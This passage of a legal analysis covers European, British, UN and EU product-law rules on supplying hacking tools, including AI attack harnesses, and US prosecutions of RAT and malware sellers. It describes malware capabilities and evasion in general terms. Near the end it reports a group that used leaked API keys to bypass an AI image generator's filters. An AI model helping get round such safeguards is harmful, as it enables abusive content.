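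The wording alarmed German testers because it omits the word "primarily". The government had said in its explanation of the bill that a criminal purpose need not be a tool's only purpose. Within weeks of the law taking effect, the magazine *TecChannel* filed a criminal complaint against Germany's federal cybersecurity agency for promoting the password cracker John the Ripper (Feil Rechtsanwälte, *Hacker-Paragraph*, 2007). The complaint did not lead to a conviction.

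Three people then challenged the section in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). One ran a penetration-testing business. Another was a Berlin professor who offered his students security tools on a public homepage and knew that a few students had misused them. The third was a Linux user worried about having the network scanner nmap on his computer.

The BVerfG declined to accept the complaints in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) because it believed none of the three complainants faced a real risk of prosecution. It had to interpret the section to reach that conclusion, and its decision remains the most detailed discussion of the purpose test by a court in Europe.

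The judges distinguished a program's purpose from its suitability for crime. Elsewhere the criminal code covers items "suitable" for forgery, so the legislature presumably meant something narrower when it wrote "purpose" in section 202c. A program therefore falls under the section only if somebody developed or modified it intending it for these crimes, and that intention also shows outwardly, for example in the program's design or in a sales policy and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Software that is merely suited to crime, even especially suited, is not covered. A broader reading would have been unconstitutional, because courts may not stretch a criminal statute beyond its wording.

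This protected the professor and the Linux user outright. The tester also collected real malware from anonymous hacker forums, and the court accepted that such programs might well meet the purpose test. He was still protected because he obtained them for tests his clients had agreed to. The court added that he could reduce any remaining risk by documenting his procedures and each client's permission.

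The court was much less reassuring about passing malware on. It followed the prevailing view among German scholars that conditional intent is enough, meaning that the person expects a crime and accepts it in order to get something else they want. A prosecutor could readily infer this acceptance if someone posts malware on the open internet, where they cannot know who will download it. German law thus covers only a narrow range of tools, but for those it covers, it requires a weaker form of intent than Article 6 does.

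The Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association, and the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the country's main computing society, told the court that this approach is mistaken because a program has no purpose of its own, only the purpose it gets from the situation in which someone uses it. The judges' requirement of outward signs partly answers this objection, since it shifts attention from the code to what the developer did and said. But developers can easily control those signs. A developer who writes "for authorised testing only" on the download page and avoids criminal forums will probably stay outside section 202c, whatever use they privately expect.

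Section 202c also spares a person who has committed the offence from punishment if they voluntarily abandon the plan and avert the danger they created, a rule borrowed from the law on counterfeiting. A maker who deletes a malicious program after publishing it would struggle to use this rule while other people's forks remained online, though the law also gives some credit for serious efforts.

### France: a legitimate motive

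French law gives more weight to the holder's reasons. Article 323-3-1 of the penal code, which dates from 2004, makes it an offence, without a legitimate motive, to import, hold, offer, transfer or make available a program "or any data" designed or specially adapted for hacking offences. The penalty is the one for the underlying offence, so a supplier can face the same maximum as an intruder.

In 2009 the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, upheld the conviction of a security professional whose website had published ways of exploiting software flaws. He said he was informing the public, but the court relied partly on his expertise, reasoning that he must have known people could misuse the material. This is awkward for researchers, because expertise is also what makes their work useful. In 2013 the French Parliament amended the law to name research and computer security as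 examples of a legitimate motive. The change should help a researcher in the same position today, but they would still need to explain credibly why they had the tool and why they shared it.

### Britain: what the supplier believes

Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers "any article", including any program or data in electronic form, whatever its purpose. In principle, a supplier could therefore commit the offence by supplying an ordinary network scanner. Liability depends on whether the person intended the article to be used in a computer misuse offence or, for a supplier, believed that this was likely.

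Britain widened the section in 2015 to comply with Article 7 of the directive, according to the official notes to *Section 42* of the Serious Crime Act 2015. The change made it an offence to obtain a tool for one's own intended crime, not only to pass it on to someone else.

Parliament did not define "likely", so much depends on the guidance for prosecutors. In the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, prosecutors learn that they must prove belief and that suspicion is not enough. They should look at what the article does and at how much thought the suspect gave to who would use it, for example whether it went to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" or onto the open internet. To judge how likely criminal use was, they should consider:

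- whether the maker developed it "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing an offence under the Act;
- whether it is available commercially on a wide scale through legitimate channels;
- whether people use it widely for legitimate purposes;
- whether it has a substantial installed base;
- how the context of the offence compares with the tool's original purpose.

The first item is muddled, since something developed primarily for crime need not have crime as its sole purpose. The next three favour established products. A commercial testing suite with thousands of corporate customers does well on all of them. A free AI framework in its first month can do badly even if it is respectable, because it has no sales channel and no record of lawful use. A large number of downloads wouldn't help much, because nobody knows who downloaded it.

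It is also unclear what "likely" means when a tool has many users. If ten thousand people download a framework, somebody will almost certainly commit a crime with it, though any one person probably won't. If the test is whether any user is likely to commit a crime, publishing almost any offensive tool would be an offence, including several that British firms use daily. Applying the test to each user separately would excuse nearly everyone who publishes openly, which seems at odds with the guidance's remark about open posting. Prosecutors have avoided the question by using discretion. The CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that wants the Act changed, objected in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* that the guidance leaves researchers without a firm answer.

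### The same sale in different countries

Suppose the tool in the earlier example is an ordinary testing framework that the programmer has not altered for his customer. As before, the customer says he wants to get into his former employer's network, and the police make an arrest before he starts.

In London the programmer has probably committed the offence in section 3A, because he supplied the framework believing that the buyer was likely to use it for a crime. In Berlin he probably has not broken section 202c, because the framework's purpose was testing. He would have been an accomplice if the buyer had broken in, but the buyer never did, and attempted illegal access is not a crime in Germany. A French court would first have to decide whether the framework was designed or specially adapted for hacking. If so, selling it to this customer would be very hard to justify as research.

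The rules also differ for the text files of hacking instructions, called skills, that AI agents use. German law and the EU directive refer to computer programs, and a court might not count plain prose as a program. The French and British rules also cover data.

| Rule | What the item must be | Required state of mind | Does it reach a plain-text skill file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Device designed or adapted primarily for crime | Direct intent that someone use it for an offence | Unclear |
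| Directive 2013/40/EU, Article 7 | Program designed or adapted primarily for crime | Intention that someone use it for an offence | Probably not |
| Germany, section 202c | Program whose purpose is crime, as shown outwardly | Expecting and accepting a crime | Probably not |
| France, Article 323-3-1 | Program or data designed or specially adapted for crime | Knowing conduct without a legitimate motive | Yes, if specially adapted |
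| Britain, section 3A (supplier) | Any article | Belief that criminal use is likely | Yes |

### Reforms that protect researchers

In response to researchers' complaints, governments have mostly loosened the offence of unauthorised access but have not changed the offence of supplying hacking tools. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who find and report security flaws. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a law on the cybersecurity of important organisations, also encourages member states to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting researchers.

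Portugal went further when it put NIS2 into national law. Decree-Law 125/2025 amended the Portuguese cybercrime law to protect people who help identify vulnerabilities in good faith, as HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* explains. The decree-law took effect on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). The new article lifts punishment for unauthorised access and interception if the person acts solely to find vulnerabilities and improve security, according to *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) by ThaiCERT, the Thai government's computer emergency team. Further conditions listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* include that the researcher must not seek economic advantage or violate personal data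 protections. The researcher must also report the flaw promptly and do no more than is needed to find it.

These conditions suit a person probing one system but fit a tool's publisher poorly, because the publisher has no particular owner to notify and can't limit what users do. The reform still helps the publisher indirectly, because a tool designed for good-faith probing is harder to describe as designed for crime if that probing is no longer punishable.

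In Germany the same logic would apply to section 202c, because preparing an act can't be a crime under that section if the act itself is no longer an offence. The Justice Ministry drafted such an exemption in 2024, but the government collapsed before it passed. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Gesellschaft für Informatik, reports that legal certainty for security research is now a goal in the governing parties' coalition agreement. That goal had not been met as of August 2026.

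The white paper's evidence of harm concerns reporting. Volunteers afraid of prosecution send their findings to the federal cybersecurity agency or the Chaos Computer Club instead of the company concerned, and those bodies are overloaded. The fear has some basis, since German courts convicted an IT specialist who had found and investigated a serious flaw in software from a company called Modern Solution. But that case concerned access rather than toolmaking, and the white paper's examples don't show that section 202c has brought many toolmakers to court.

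British reform is further along but much narrower. The government announced changes to the Computer Misuse Act in May 2026, after amendments to at least three other bills had failed. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) quotes its promise to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". People briefed on the details were unimpressed, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. The planned defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop once they identified a flaw, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals accredited through the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people, or 0.4% of the profession, currently hold that accreditation.

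The accredited person would also have to run the scan personally. The Record's sources pointed out that the plan doesn't mention AI agents, which many firms already use to look for flaws. If a scan by an agent doesn't count as personal, the defence would not cover this existing practice. The government is reportedly worried that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. That worry is a stronger argument against a general public-interest defence than against this one, which most working testers could not use.

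The same package would create civil orders letting authorities restrict people they consider a continuing cyber threat, even before there is enough evidence to prosecute (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*). The National Crime Agency expects the orders in late 2027 or early 2028. Police base their case for them on a teenage intruder who kept breaching bail. The bill's wording will determine whether a court could also impose one on someone who only supplies tools.

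### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and more than sixty states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect ninety days after the fortieth state ratifies it. Its Article 11 closely follows Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, with the same purpose test and intent requirement, a similar exclusion for authorised testing and a similar right to enter reservations.

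Because the wording is so similar, researchers who object to the treaty mainly worry about who will apply it and the rules around it. In February 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, sent the negotiators a statement on behalf of more than a hundred researchers and organisations. They wanted the treaty to require harmful intent for the hacking offences and to include binding protections for good-faith research. The adopted treaty lets each state decide whether to require dishonest intent for illegal access. Another clause encourages states to recognise the contribution of legitimate researchers, but only as far as domestic law allows.

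The objection is strongest in countries where uninvited access is a crime whatever the motive. There, a tool for independent research can count as a tool for crime, and "authorised testing" covers only people the owner has invited. The treaty also lacks a detailed explanatory report like the Budapest Convention's, which comments on dual-use devices, and it is open to governments that have used cybercrime laws against journalists and critics. However, states have had similar language under the Budapest Convention for more than twenty years and have prosecuted few researchers for their tools. That record comes largely from countries with independent courts, so it offers only modest reassurance about other countries.

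### The AI Act

Criminal law depends on purpose and belief, but EU product law imposes duties on companies that put products on the market, whether or not anyone intends harm. Most of the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, does not apply to AI attack tools.

The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The other covers research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A university's experimental hacking agent could fall under the first exclusion, but a framework offered to professional security testers could not, because commercial testing is not scientific research.

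A further exclusion covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they involve prohibited practices, are high-risk or have transparency duties. The prohibited practices include social scoring and harmful manipulation, but not hacking. The high-risk categories include tools for hiring and policing, but an attack framework normally fits none of them.

The EU AI Act's transparency rules require providers to mark machine-generated text as such and to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. These rules could apply even to an open-source framework that writes deceptive emails to a client's staff during an authorised test, although labelling the emails would spoil the test.

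The parts of the EU's AI Act most relevant to hacking apply to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. All these providers must document their models, though the requirements are lighter for open-source releases. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, with no exception for open-source releases. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model as having it. Providers of these models must test them, including with adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act's recitals list offensive cyber capabilities as one such risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who break these rules.

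A voluntary code of practice for these companies lists cyber offence, including lowering the barriers for malicious actors, among four risks that signatories must always assess. It also expects testers to get as much out of a model as realistic attackers could, which means trying it with tools and scaffolding like those in an attack framework. Signatories therefore have to take account of harnesses that other people write. This only helps where the model's maker complies. The attackers described in the FBI's ARTEX warning mostly used cheap DeepSeek models. The Act applies to a Chinese company that puts a model on the EU market, but downloaded copies keep working whatever a regulator orders.

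A harness that ships without a model does not meet the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which is one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The harness passes messages between a user, a set of programs and somebody else's model, and does no inferring itself. It is also not a general-purpose model, so the systemic-risk duties don't apply to its maker, and writing a harness does not modify the model it calls.

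The maker's position changes if the product comes connected to a model. The Act recognises "downstream providers", who build AI systems on models that others supply. A company that sells a hosted attack service with a model already running inside it has plainly provided an AI system. If the user installs free code and enters their own account key for a model of their choice, it is more natural to say that the user assembled the system. A harness with a default model and a blank space for the key, which is common, falls between these cases, and a regulator could argue either way. Outside the high-risk categories, the answer has limited effect, because even a maker who counts as a provider has few duties beyond the transparency rules.

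### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers harnesses more easily. It applies to software and hardware, with or without AI, whose expected use involves a connection to a device or network, and it includes components sold separately. A harness without a model therefore qualifies. A model rented from an unrelated company isn't part of the manufacturer's product, because remote processing counts only if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it.

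The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to software that is supplied commercially, so free and open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise is outside it. Charging for the software brings it under the Act, and so can charging more than cost for technical support or using the software to sell another service. Foundations and other organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects meant for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards" and face no fines. A hobbyist who posts an attack framework for free has no duties under the Act, while a company selling the same code with a support contract will have the full duties once they begin in December 2027.

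Those duties mostly concern the security of the product itself. A manufacturer must assess risks, ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates. A vendor of attack software could do all of this and still sell a tool that works just as well for criminals. One requirement does concern other systems, since a product should minimise its negative impact on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. Read literally, a program that tests whether a server will crash might struggle to meet this requirement, but it applies in light of the manufacturer's risk assessment and seems aimed at careless design.

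Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. If criminals use a commercial attack framework to break into a hospital through a flaw in its software, the software's maker has to report the flaw under that rule, but the framework's maker does not. Petersen and colleagues see a contradiction between the EU's requirement that companies report flaws and German criminal law, which deters the outsiders who find them.

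## Court cases against people who built or sold hacking tools

The toolmakers imprisoned so far were convicted under ordinary criminal law, mostly in the United States, which has no general offence of supplying hacking tools. Prosecutors there instead charged them with conspiracy, aiding and abetting other people's break-ins, or selling and advertising interception devices.

Many of the defendants sold remote access tools, or RATs, which let one person control another's computer from a distance. IT departments use similar products to fix staff laptops, but the same functions let a stranger read files and switch on a webcam. Several sellers of criminal RATs have said that their intended customers were IT departments.

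### Blackshades and LuminosityLink

Alex Yücel, a Swede, owned the organisation that sold the Blackshades remote access tool (RAT) from 2010, typically for $40. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swedish Co-Creator Of “Blackshades” Malware That Enabled Users Around The World*, buyers could record a victim's keystrokes, steal passwords, watch through the webcam and use the infected computer to attack websites. Yücel paid staff to advertise the program on forums and answer customers' questions. Several thousand people in more than 100 countries bought it and infected more than half a million computers. Sales came to just over $350,000 in three and a half years.

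The hardest feature to justify was a set of tools that spread the infection by using a machine the buyer already controlled to send malicious links to the victim's contacts in the victim's name. An IT department has no reason to do this. Yücel pleaded guilty to computer hacking in February 2015, and a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced him to 57 months in prison.

An administrator of the business got a year and a day in prison, as did a customer who had spied on victims through their webcams. Another customer, who had stolen account information from more than 400 people, got two years. Yücel, the supplier, got more than double that. Michael Hogue, who wrote the program with him, made a cooperation deal and helped American and European police round up about 100 users, according to The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One*. Paid tools are attractive targets for prosecutors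 partly because the seller usually has a list of customers.

Colton Grubbs, a young programmer from Kentucky, registered a company called Luminosity Security Solutions LLC and described his LuminosityLink RAT as a legitimate tool for systems administrators. He gave up that claim in his *Plea Agreement* (2018) in the Eastern District of Kentucky, where he admitted selling the program for $39.99 to more than 6,000 customers while knowing that some of them would use it to break into computers.

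Grubbs had advertised the program on HackForums, a large English-language site, in a section for hacking tools. He stressed that a buyer could install it remotely without the victim noticing, stop security software from removing it, and earn virtual currency with the victim's computer and electricity. He also posted advice on "crypters", which hide a program from antivirus software, and privately answered customers who asked how to control victims' machines undetected. At least nineteen other forum members joined his volunteer support team, and he monitored its group chat.

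When PayPal banned Grubbs for selling malware, he found another user to collect the payments. In July 2017 he learned that the FBI was about to search his apartment. He gave his laptop to his roommate to hide, removed his hard drives, and three days later moved 114 bitcoin to new addresses. He pleaded guilty to a separate count for this concealment, to conspiring to launder money, and to conspiring to access computers and obtain information, so prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended damage. The judge sentenced him to 30 months, and he forfeited the bitcoin, then worth more than $725,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes*.

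Almost anyone who sells an offensive tool knows that some customers might commit crimes with it. Under *Falcone*, the Supreme Court case about sugar sold to illegal distillers, that knowledge alone does not make the seller a conspirator. But Grubbs also helped specific customers commit specific unlawful acts, and organised other people to do the same.

### NanoCore and the administration-tool defence

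Taylor Huddleston had a better case, because in public he had behaved much like a responsible vendor. He began writing the NanoCore RAT in late 2012 and sold it for $25. He told The Daily Beast that he had hoped to sell it to school IT administrators, technical support firms and worried parents. NanoCore could log keystrokes, download stored passwords and switch on a webcam, and it shared some features with commercial products such as GoToMyPC.

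Huddleston announced NanoCore on HackForums, where he already had friends, and was soon telling customers not to commit crimes with it. Another of his programs, Net Seal, let developers control who could run their software, and he used it to disable the copies of buyers who boasted of hacking. When people posted video tutorials on infecting victims, he changed NanoCore's control panel to show the user's licence number so that he could identify them. He also removed the password-stealing and keystroke-logging functions, and customers complained that he had taken out the main features. Some retaliated with fraudulent payments, and others cracked his copy protection and spread free versions.

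Prosecutors charged Huddleston in early 2017 with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting intrusions. Much of the indictment concerned Net Seal. Zachary Shames, a college student, had used Net Seal to distribute a keystroke logger, which he sold to some 3,000 people who used it to get into 16,000 computers. Prosecutors counted more than 25,000 payments to Huddleston from Net Seal customers, at least a thousand of them from Shames.

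Allison Nixon of the security firm Flashpoint gave Krebs on Security (2017) a less flattering explanation of Net Seal. She said PayPal kept suspending HackForums vendors because of their links to crime, so vendors valued a system that could collect payments and block buyers who reversed them. On this account, cutting off a customer's licence was a normal part of getting paid and did not show that Huddleston had designed the system to fight crime.

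The administration-tool defence still had serious supporters. Anthony Kasza of Palo Alto Networks told The Daily Beast that Huddleston could plausibly have created the tool for legitimate reasons, though RAT authors commonly say so, and that the features were not "inherently malicious or benign". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that criminal liability over dual-use technology typically requires clear intent to promote the criminal use. Mark Rumold of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Krebs on Security that no precise set of facts would turn a lawful sale into a conspiracy, and guessed that the government would rather avoid a trial.

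Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. He admitted that he had intended his products for malicious use, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017). Krebs on Security (2018) reported that he had denied responsibility for his customers' actions until prosecutors produced Skype logs showing that he routinely helped buyers work out how to take over computers secretly. In February 2018 the judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

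The defence failed here because private messages contradicted the public warnings. The warnings and licence revocations still mattered. Had the private record matched them, the government would have had a much weaker case, and it is hard to say whether it would have brought one. The aiding and abetting charge alone carried up to ten years, and the indictment also included a conspiracy charge. A defendant facing those charges has a reason to accept the government's account of his intentions, including parts he might have disputed.

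Huddleston also complained of a double standard, since criminals use TeamViewer and VNC too, but the FBI does not raid their makers' offices. The complaint has some merit, because an established company can point to corporate contracts, while a lone programmer who announces his work among the people who taught him to code may have nothing comparable. Nixon answered that software from HackForums was dangerous even for honest buyers, since some developers there had built in secret access for themselves, as the creator of Blackshades did. That is a good reason for a buyer to prefer TeamViewer, but unlike the Skype logs, it is not evidence that any particular seller meant to help criminals.

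The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* describes the man's offence as aiding and abetting intrusions "by selling malicious software" to people who then used it to steal information. The facts he admitted were much narrower than this description, which, taken literally, would bring complicity close to the British offence of supplying hacking tools.

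### Spyware for suspicious partners

Hammad Akbar ran a company in Pakistan that sold StealthGenie, a phone app that recorded calls and messages without the phone's owner knowing. In 2014 prosecutors in Virginia charged him under section 2512, the wiretap statute that bans devices "primarily useful" for secret interception. They quoted his business plan, according to which most buyers would be people who suspected their partners of cheating. Some of the features could have suited an employer or a parent monitoring a phone openly, but the app was hard for an ordinary user to detect. Akbar pleaded guilty to selling and advertising an interception device, and the judge sentenced him to time served and a $500,000 fine.

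The charge was much easier to prove than complicity would have been, because prosecutors did not need to connect Akbar to any particular spouse.

Australia has a general supply offence, and in July 2022 the Australian Federal Police used it to charge Jacob Keen over Imminent Monitor, another RAT sold to HackForums members. They accused him of creating the program at 15 and selling it to more than 14,500 people in 128 countries for about A$35 each. The charges included producing and supplying data with intent that somebody use it for a computer offence, and dealing in the proceeds of crime.

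The Imminent Monitor case is also unusual for its evidence about buyers. Police identified 201 buyers in Australia and found that about 14% of those who had paid through PayPal were named on domestic violence orders. This is strong evidence of who wanted the product, but weaker evidence of Keen's state of mind unless he also knew it. A seller who never asks who his customers are rarely knows this about them.

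### Scan4You and the jury

Ruslans Bondars is the only one of these RAT, spyware and malware sellers whose case went to a jury, which found him guilty. He and his childhood friend Jurijs Martisevs built Scan4You, an online service that told users whether antivirus programs would detect a file. The service did not itself break into anything. Ordinary scanning services pass suspicious files on to antivirus companies, which then learn to block them. Scan4You did not, so a malware author could keep adjusting a program and rescanning it until no antivirus program detected it.

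An honest red team might also want anonymous scanning, because a payload that reaches antivirus companies stops being useful for testing. At trial, Bondars tried to show a legitimate need for it. His lawyers wanted to use the FBI's reliance on information from Trend Micro, an antivirus company that he accused of getting into Scan4You's administration page.

According to the Fourth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (2020), the government answered with evidence about how Bondars and Martisevs ran Scan4You. They had marketed the service on hacking forums, advertised other people's malware on its website, made agreements with prolific hackers and used the service to develop their own malware. In 2013 Martisevs told Bondars that American authorities were investigating Scan4You, and Bondars replied that they needed to be discreet. Martisevs later sent him news of a partner's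 arrest in Britain and an article on criminal services that called theirs perhaps the best known of its kind. They discussed scaling back but carried on as usual.

After a five-day trial, the jury convicted Bondars of conspiring to violate the hacking statute, conspiring to commit wire fraud, and aiding and abetting intrusions. It acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 168 months, about three times Yücel's sentence. His sentence was probably longer in part because he didn't plead guilty, which could have reduced it, and because conspiracy to commit wire fraud carries up to twenty years.

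Bondars had asked the trial judge to tell the jury that merely selling something to a criminal is not a conspiracy. The judge refused, and on appeal the Fourth Circuit upheld the refusal without deciding whether such an instruction is available to toolmakers in general. The court found little possibility that the jury had convicted him for being a mere seller, because the evidence of his intentions was extensive and his agreement with Martisevs was itself a conspiracy. The instructions also required jurors to find that he knew the conspiracy's purpose and deliberately joined it.

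He also objected that the verdict form let the jury convict if he knew "a" crime was under way, rather than "the" crime in the indictment, which he said might cover any offence by any unknown user. The judges disagreed because the form also required that he intended to further *that* crime. They added that he did not have to know each conspirator's identity. A seller can therefore be guilty without knowing a customer's name, but must know of a crime and intend to further it.

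Bondars relied on *Superior Growers* (1992), in which the Sixth Circuit threw out charges against the owner of a garden supply shop and an employee accused of helping people grow marijuana. The indictment had listed lawful sales without alleging that the pair knew of any actual growing and meant to assist it. The Fourth Circuit thought the Scan4You jury had received the guidance missing in that case. In a case about an AI framework, *Superior Growers* is probably the more useful precedent for the defence, since an indictment that described only the product and its number of downloads would have the same weakness.

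### Marcus Hutchins and Kronos

The Marcus Hutchins case worried security researchers most. In May 2017 he found a way to halt WannaCry, a worm that was crippling computers around the world. In August the FBI arrested him at Las Vegas airport as he was returning to Britain from a hacker conference. The charges concerned code he had written years earlier, and some researchers feared that the government had begun prosecuting people for writing malware.

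In the *Plea Agreement, USA v. Hutchins et al* (2019), filed in the Eastern District of Wisconsin, Hutchins admitted that between 2012 and 2016 he helped create UPAS Kit and Kronos, which stole banking details by capturing what victims typed into their browsers. A partner called "Vinny" advertised them on criminal forums, at up to $3,000 for Kronos, and shared the profits with him. They used a YouTube video to show buyers how Kronos worked.

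Chat logs provided evidence of what Hutchins knew. He sent Kronos to a man in California, who was secretly an FBI source, knowing the man was involved in breaking into cash machines and shop payment systems, and then helped him get it working. He also told the man that he had hoped to make about $100,000 a year but had made only $8,000 from five sales, and that he would not sell Kronos himself because it was "too risky". Unlike Grubbs and Huddleston, he could not plausibly present his program as a legitimate product, because systems administrators have little use for software built to steal banking details from browsers and hide from antivirus software.

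Hutchins relied mainly on legal arguments. emptywheel's *After Reiterating Orin Kerr's Arguments* (2018) summarises the motion to dismiss. His lawyers argued that Kronos stole data without damaging the computers it infected, so nobody could have intended damage, and that software is not a "device" under the wiretap law. In *United States v. Hutchins*, Judge J.P. Stadtmueller adopted a magistrate's recommendation to deny every motion. emptywheel's *MalwareTech’s Judge Seems More Sympathetic to Hutchins about the Intent of Prosecution* reproduces the passage in which he noted that most courts to consider the issue had been open to treating software as a device. On damage, he held only that the indictment's wording was sufficient and left the proof for trial.

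The point about damage remains unsettled because there was no trial, only one defendant's concession in a plea bargain. Hutchins accepted that installing the malware "removes, replaces, and modifies" space and information on a computer and thereby impairs its integrity. Nearly any program changes a computer in these ways when installed. If a court adopted this reading, the damage offence would cover many tools that only copy data, including most of what an AI framework might leave on a server.

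Hutchins pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to advertising an interception device, and prosecutors dropped the other eight counts. In July 2019 Judge Stadtmueller sentenced him to time served and a year's supervised release. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the judge said WannaCry was far more damaging than the malware Hutchins had written. According to Courthouse News, he also waived all fines and said that Hutchins had "turned a corner". Hutchins's later work for the public therefore reduced his sentence but was no defence to the charges.

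### The facts prosecutors relied on

| Tool and defendant | How it reached buyers | Main evidence of what he knew or intended | Basis of conviction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackshades, Yücel | Hacker forums and own website, about $40 | Tools for spreading infections; paid support staff | Guilty plea: computer hacking | 57 months |
| NanoCore, Huddleston | HackForums, $25 | Skype logs of help with secret takeovers; Net Seal dealings with Shames | Guilty plea: aiding and abetting intrusions | 33 months |
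| LuminosityLink, Grubbs | HackForums and own website, $39.99 | Private answers on avoiding detection; support team; hidden evidence | Guilty plea: conspiracy, money laundering, hiding property | 30 months |
| StealthGenie, Akbar | Online sales to the public | Business plan aimed at suspicious partners | Guilty plea: selling and advertising an interception device | Time served, $500,000 fine |
| Scan4You, Bondars | Hacking forums | Messages about concealment; carried on after learning of an investigation | Jury verdict: conspiracy, aiding and abetting intrusions | 168 months |
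| Kronos, Hutchins | Criminal forums, through a partner, up to $3,000 | Chats with a buyer he believed to be a criminal | Guilty plea: conspiracy, advertising an interception device | Time served |

Prosecutors could easily find some of this evidence against honest testers too. Commercial red-team products hide from antivirus software because a client learns little from a test that the antivirus stops immediately. Their vendors also answer support questions. Selling on a forum full of novice criminals looks bad, and prosecutors named HackForums eight times in Huddleston's indictment, but many legitimate security professionals learned their trade on similar forums.

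Helping with a specific unlawful act is much harder to explain innocently. Grubbs, Huddleston and Hutchins all gave such help in writing, to people whose purposes were plain from the conversation. These messages provided the link that *Direct Sales* and *Smith & Wesson* both require between a seller and a particular crime that the seller wanted to succeed.

Continuing to sell a tool after a warning falls somewhere in between. Any popular tool eventually appears in a security company's report on some attack, and a maker who keeps selling it has learned only that misuse occurs. Bondars learned that the police were investigating his own service and responded by talking about how to hide, and that response hurt him more than the knowledge did. A developer who reacted to the same news by asking a lawyer and refusing suspicious customers would leave a very different record. Park and Albert similarly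 suggest that a researcher whose tool turns out to be in wide criminal use should consider reasonable mitigations and consult a lawyer.

The table is a poor guide to what the law forbids, because five of the six convictions came from guilty pleas. The Fourth Circuit's Scan4You opinion is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent even within that circuit. The district judge's ruling in Wisconsin does not bind other courts either.

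The cases are also a skewed sample. Prosecutors pick defendants they expect to convict, and people without incriminating chats rarely appear in court, which helps explain why nearly everyone who does appear has them. Grimmelmann also suspected that the government goes after developers because they are easier to find than their anonymous users. All six men made money from their tools or tried to, and none had simply published free code. That could be because prosecutors believe publishing free code is lawful, or because it is hard to prove anything about a person who never spoke to a user, and the cases don't show which.

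### Brokers, spyware companies and stolen keys

Sellers whose customers are governments or companies have been prosecuted for other reasons. Carlos Guerrero resold interception devices and hacking services to clients in Mexico and the United States, but he also used the equipment himself. According to his *Plea Agreement*, in December 2015 he and an associate used one of the devices to listen to a business competitor's calls. Peter Williams, an Australian who had been a general manager at an American defence contractor, sold sensitive exploit components to a Russian broker. He was sentenced to 87 months, the longest sentence among these cases after Bondars's, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* presents the crime as the sale of trade secrets stolen from his employer. Prosecutors would have needed a different charge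 if he had found the flaws himself.

In 2019, WhatsApp sued NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus phone spyware, after Pegasus had reached about 1,400 phones through WhatsApp's servers. NSO argued that it only supplied the spyware and that its government customers operated it. In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in California that NSO itself had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the state's computer crime law and WhatsApp's terms of service. She also penalised the company for not producing its source code as ordered.

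In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October, Judge Hamilton ruled that the punitive award was out of proportion to the actual loss and cut it to about $4 million. She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed.

NSO lost because it had itself used WhatsApp's servers to develop and deliver its spyware. The ruling is therefore narrower than some people suggest when they cite it as a warning to everyone who sells spyware. A developer who hands over a program and never touches the target's systems is in a different position. The AI company most like NSO is one that runs an attack agent on its own servers against targets its customers enter, because the company itself would be sending the traffic.

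Microsoft has sued people who built a tool for abusing AI, rather than a tool that uses AI to hack. In December 2024 it filed a complaint in Virginia against ten unnamed people. The group had collected leaked API keys, the codes that identify paying customers to an online service, and written software that used them to reach Microsoft's image generator and bypass its filters. The group's customers used this access to make prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

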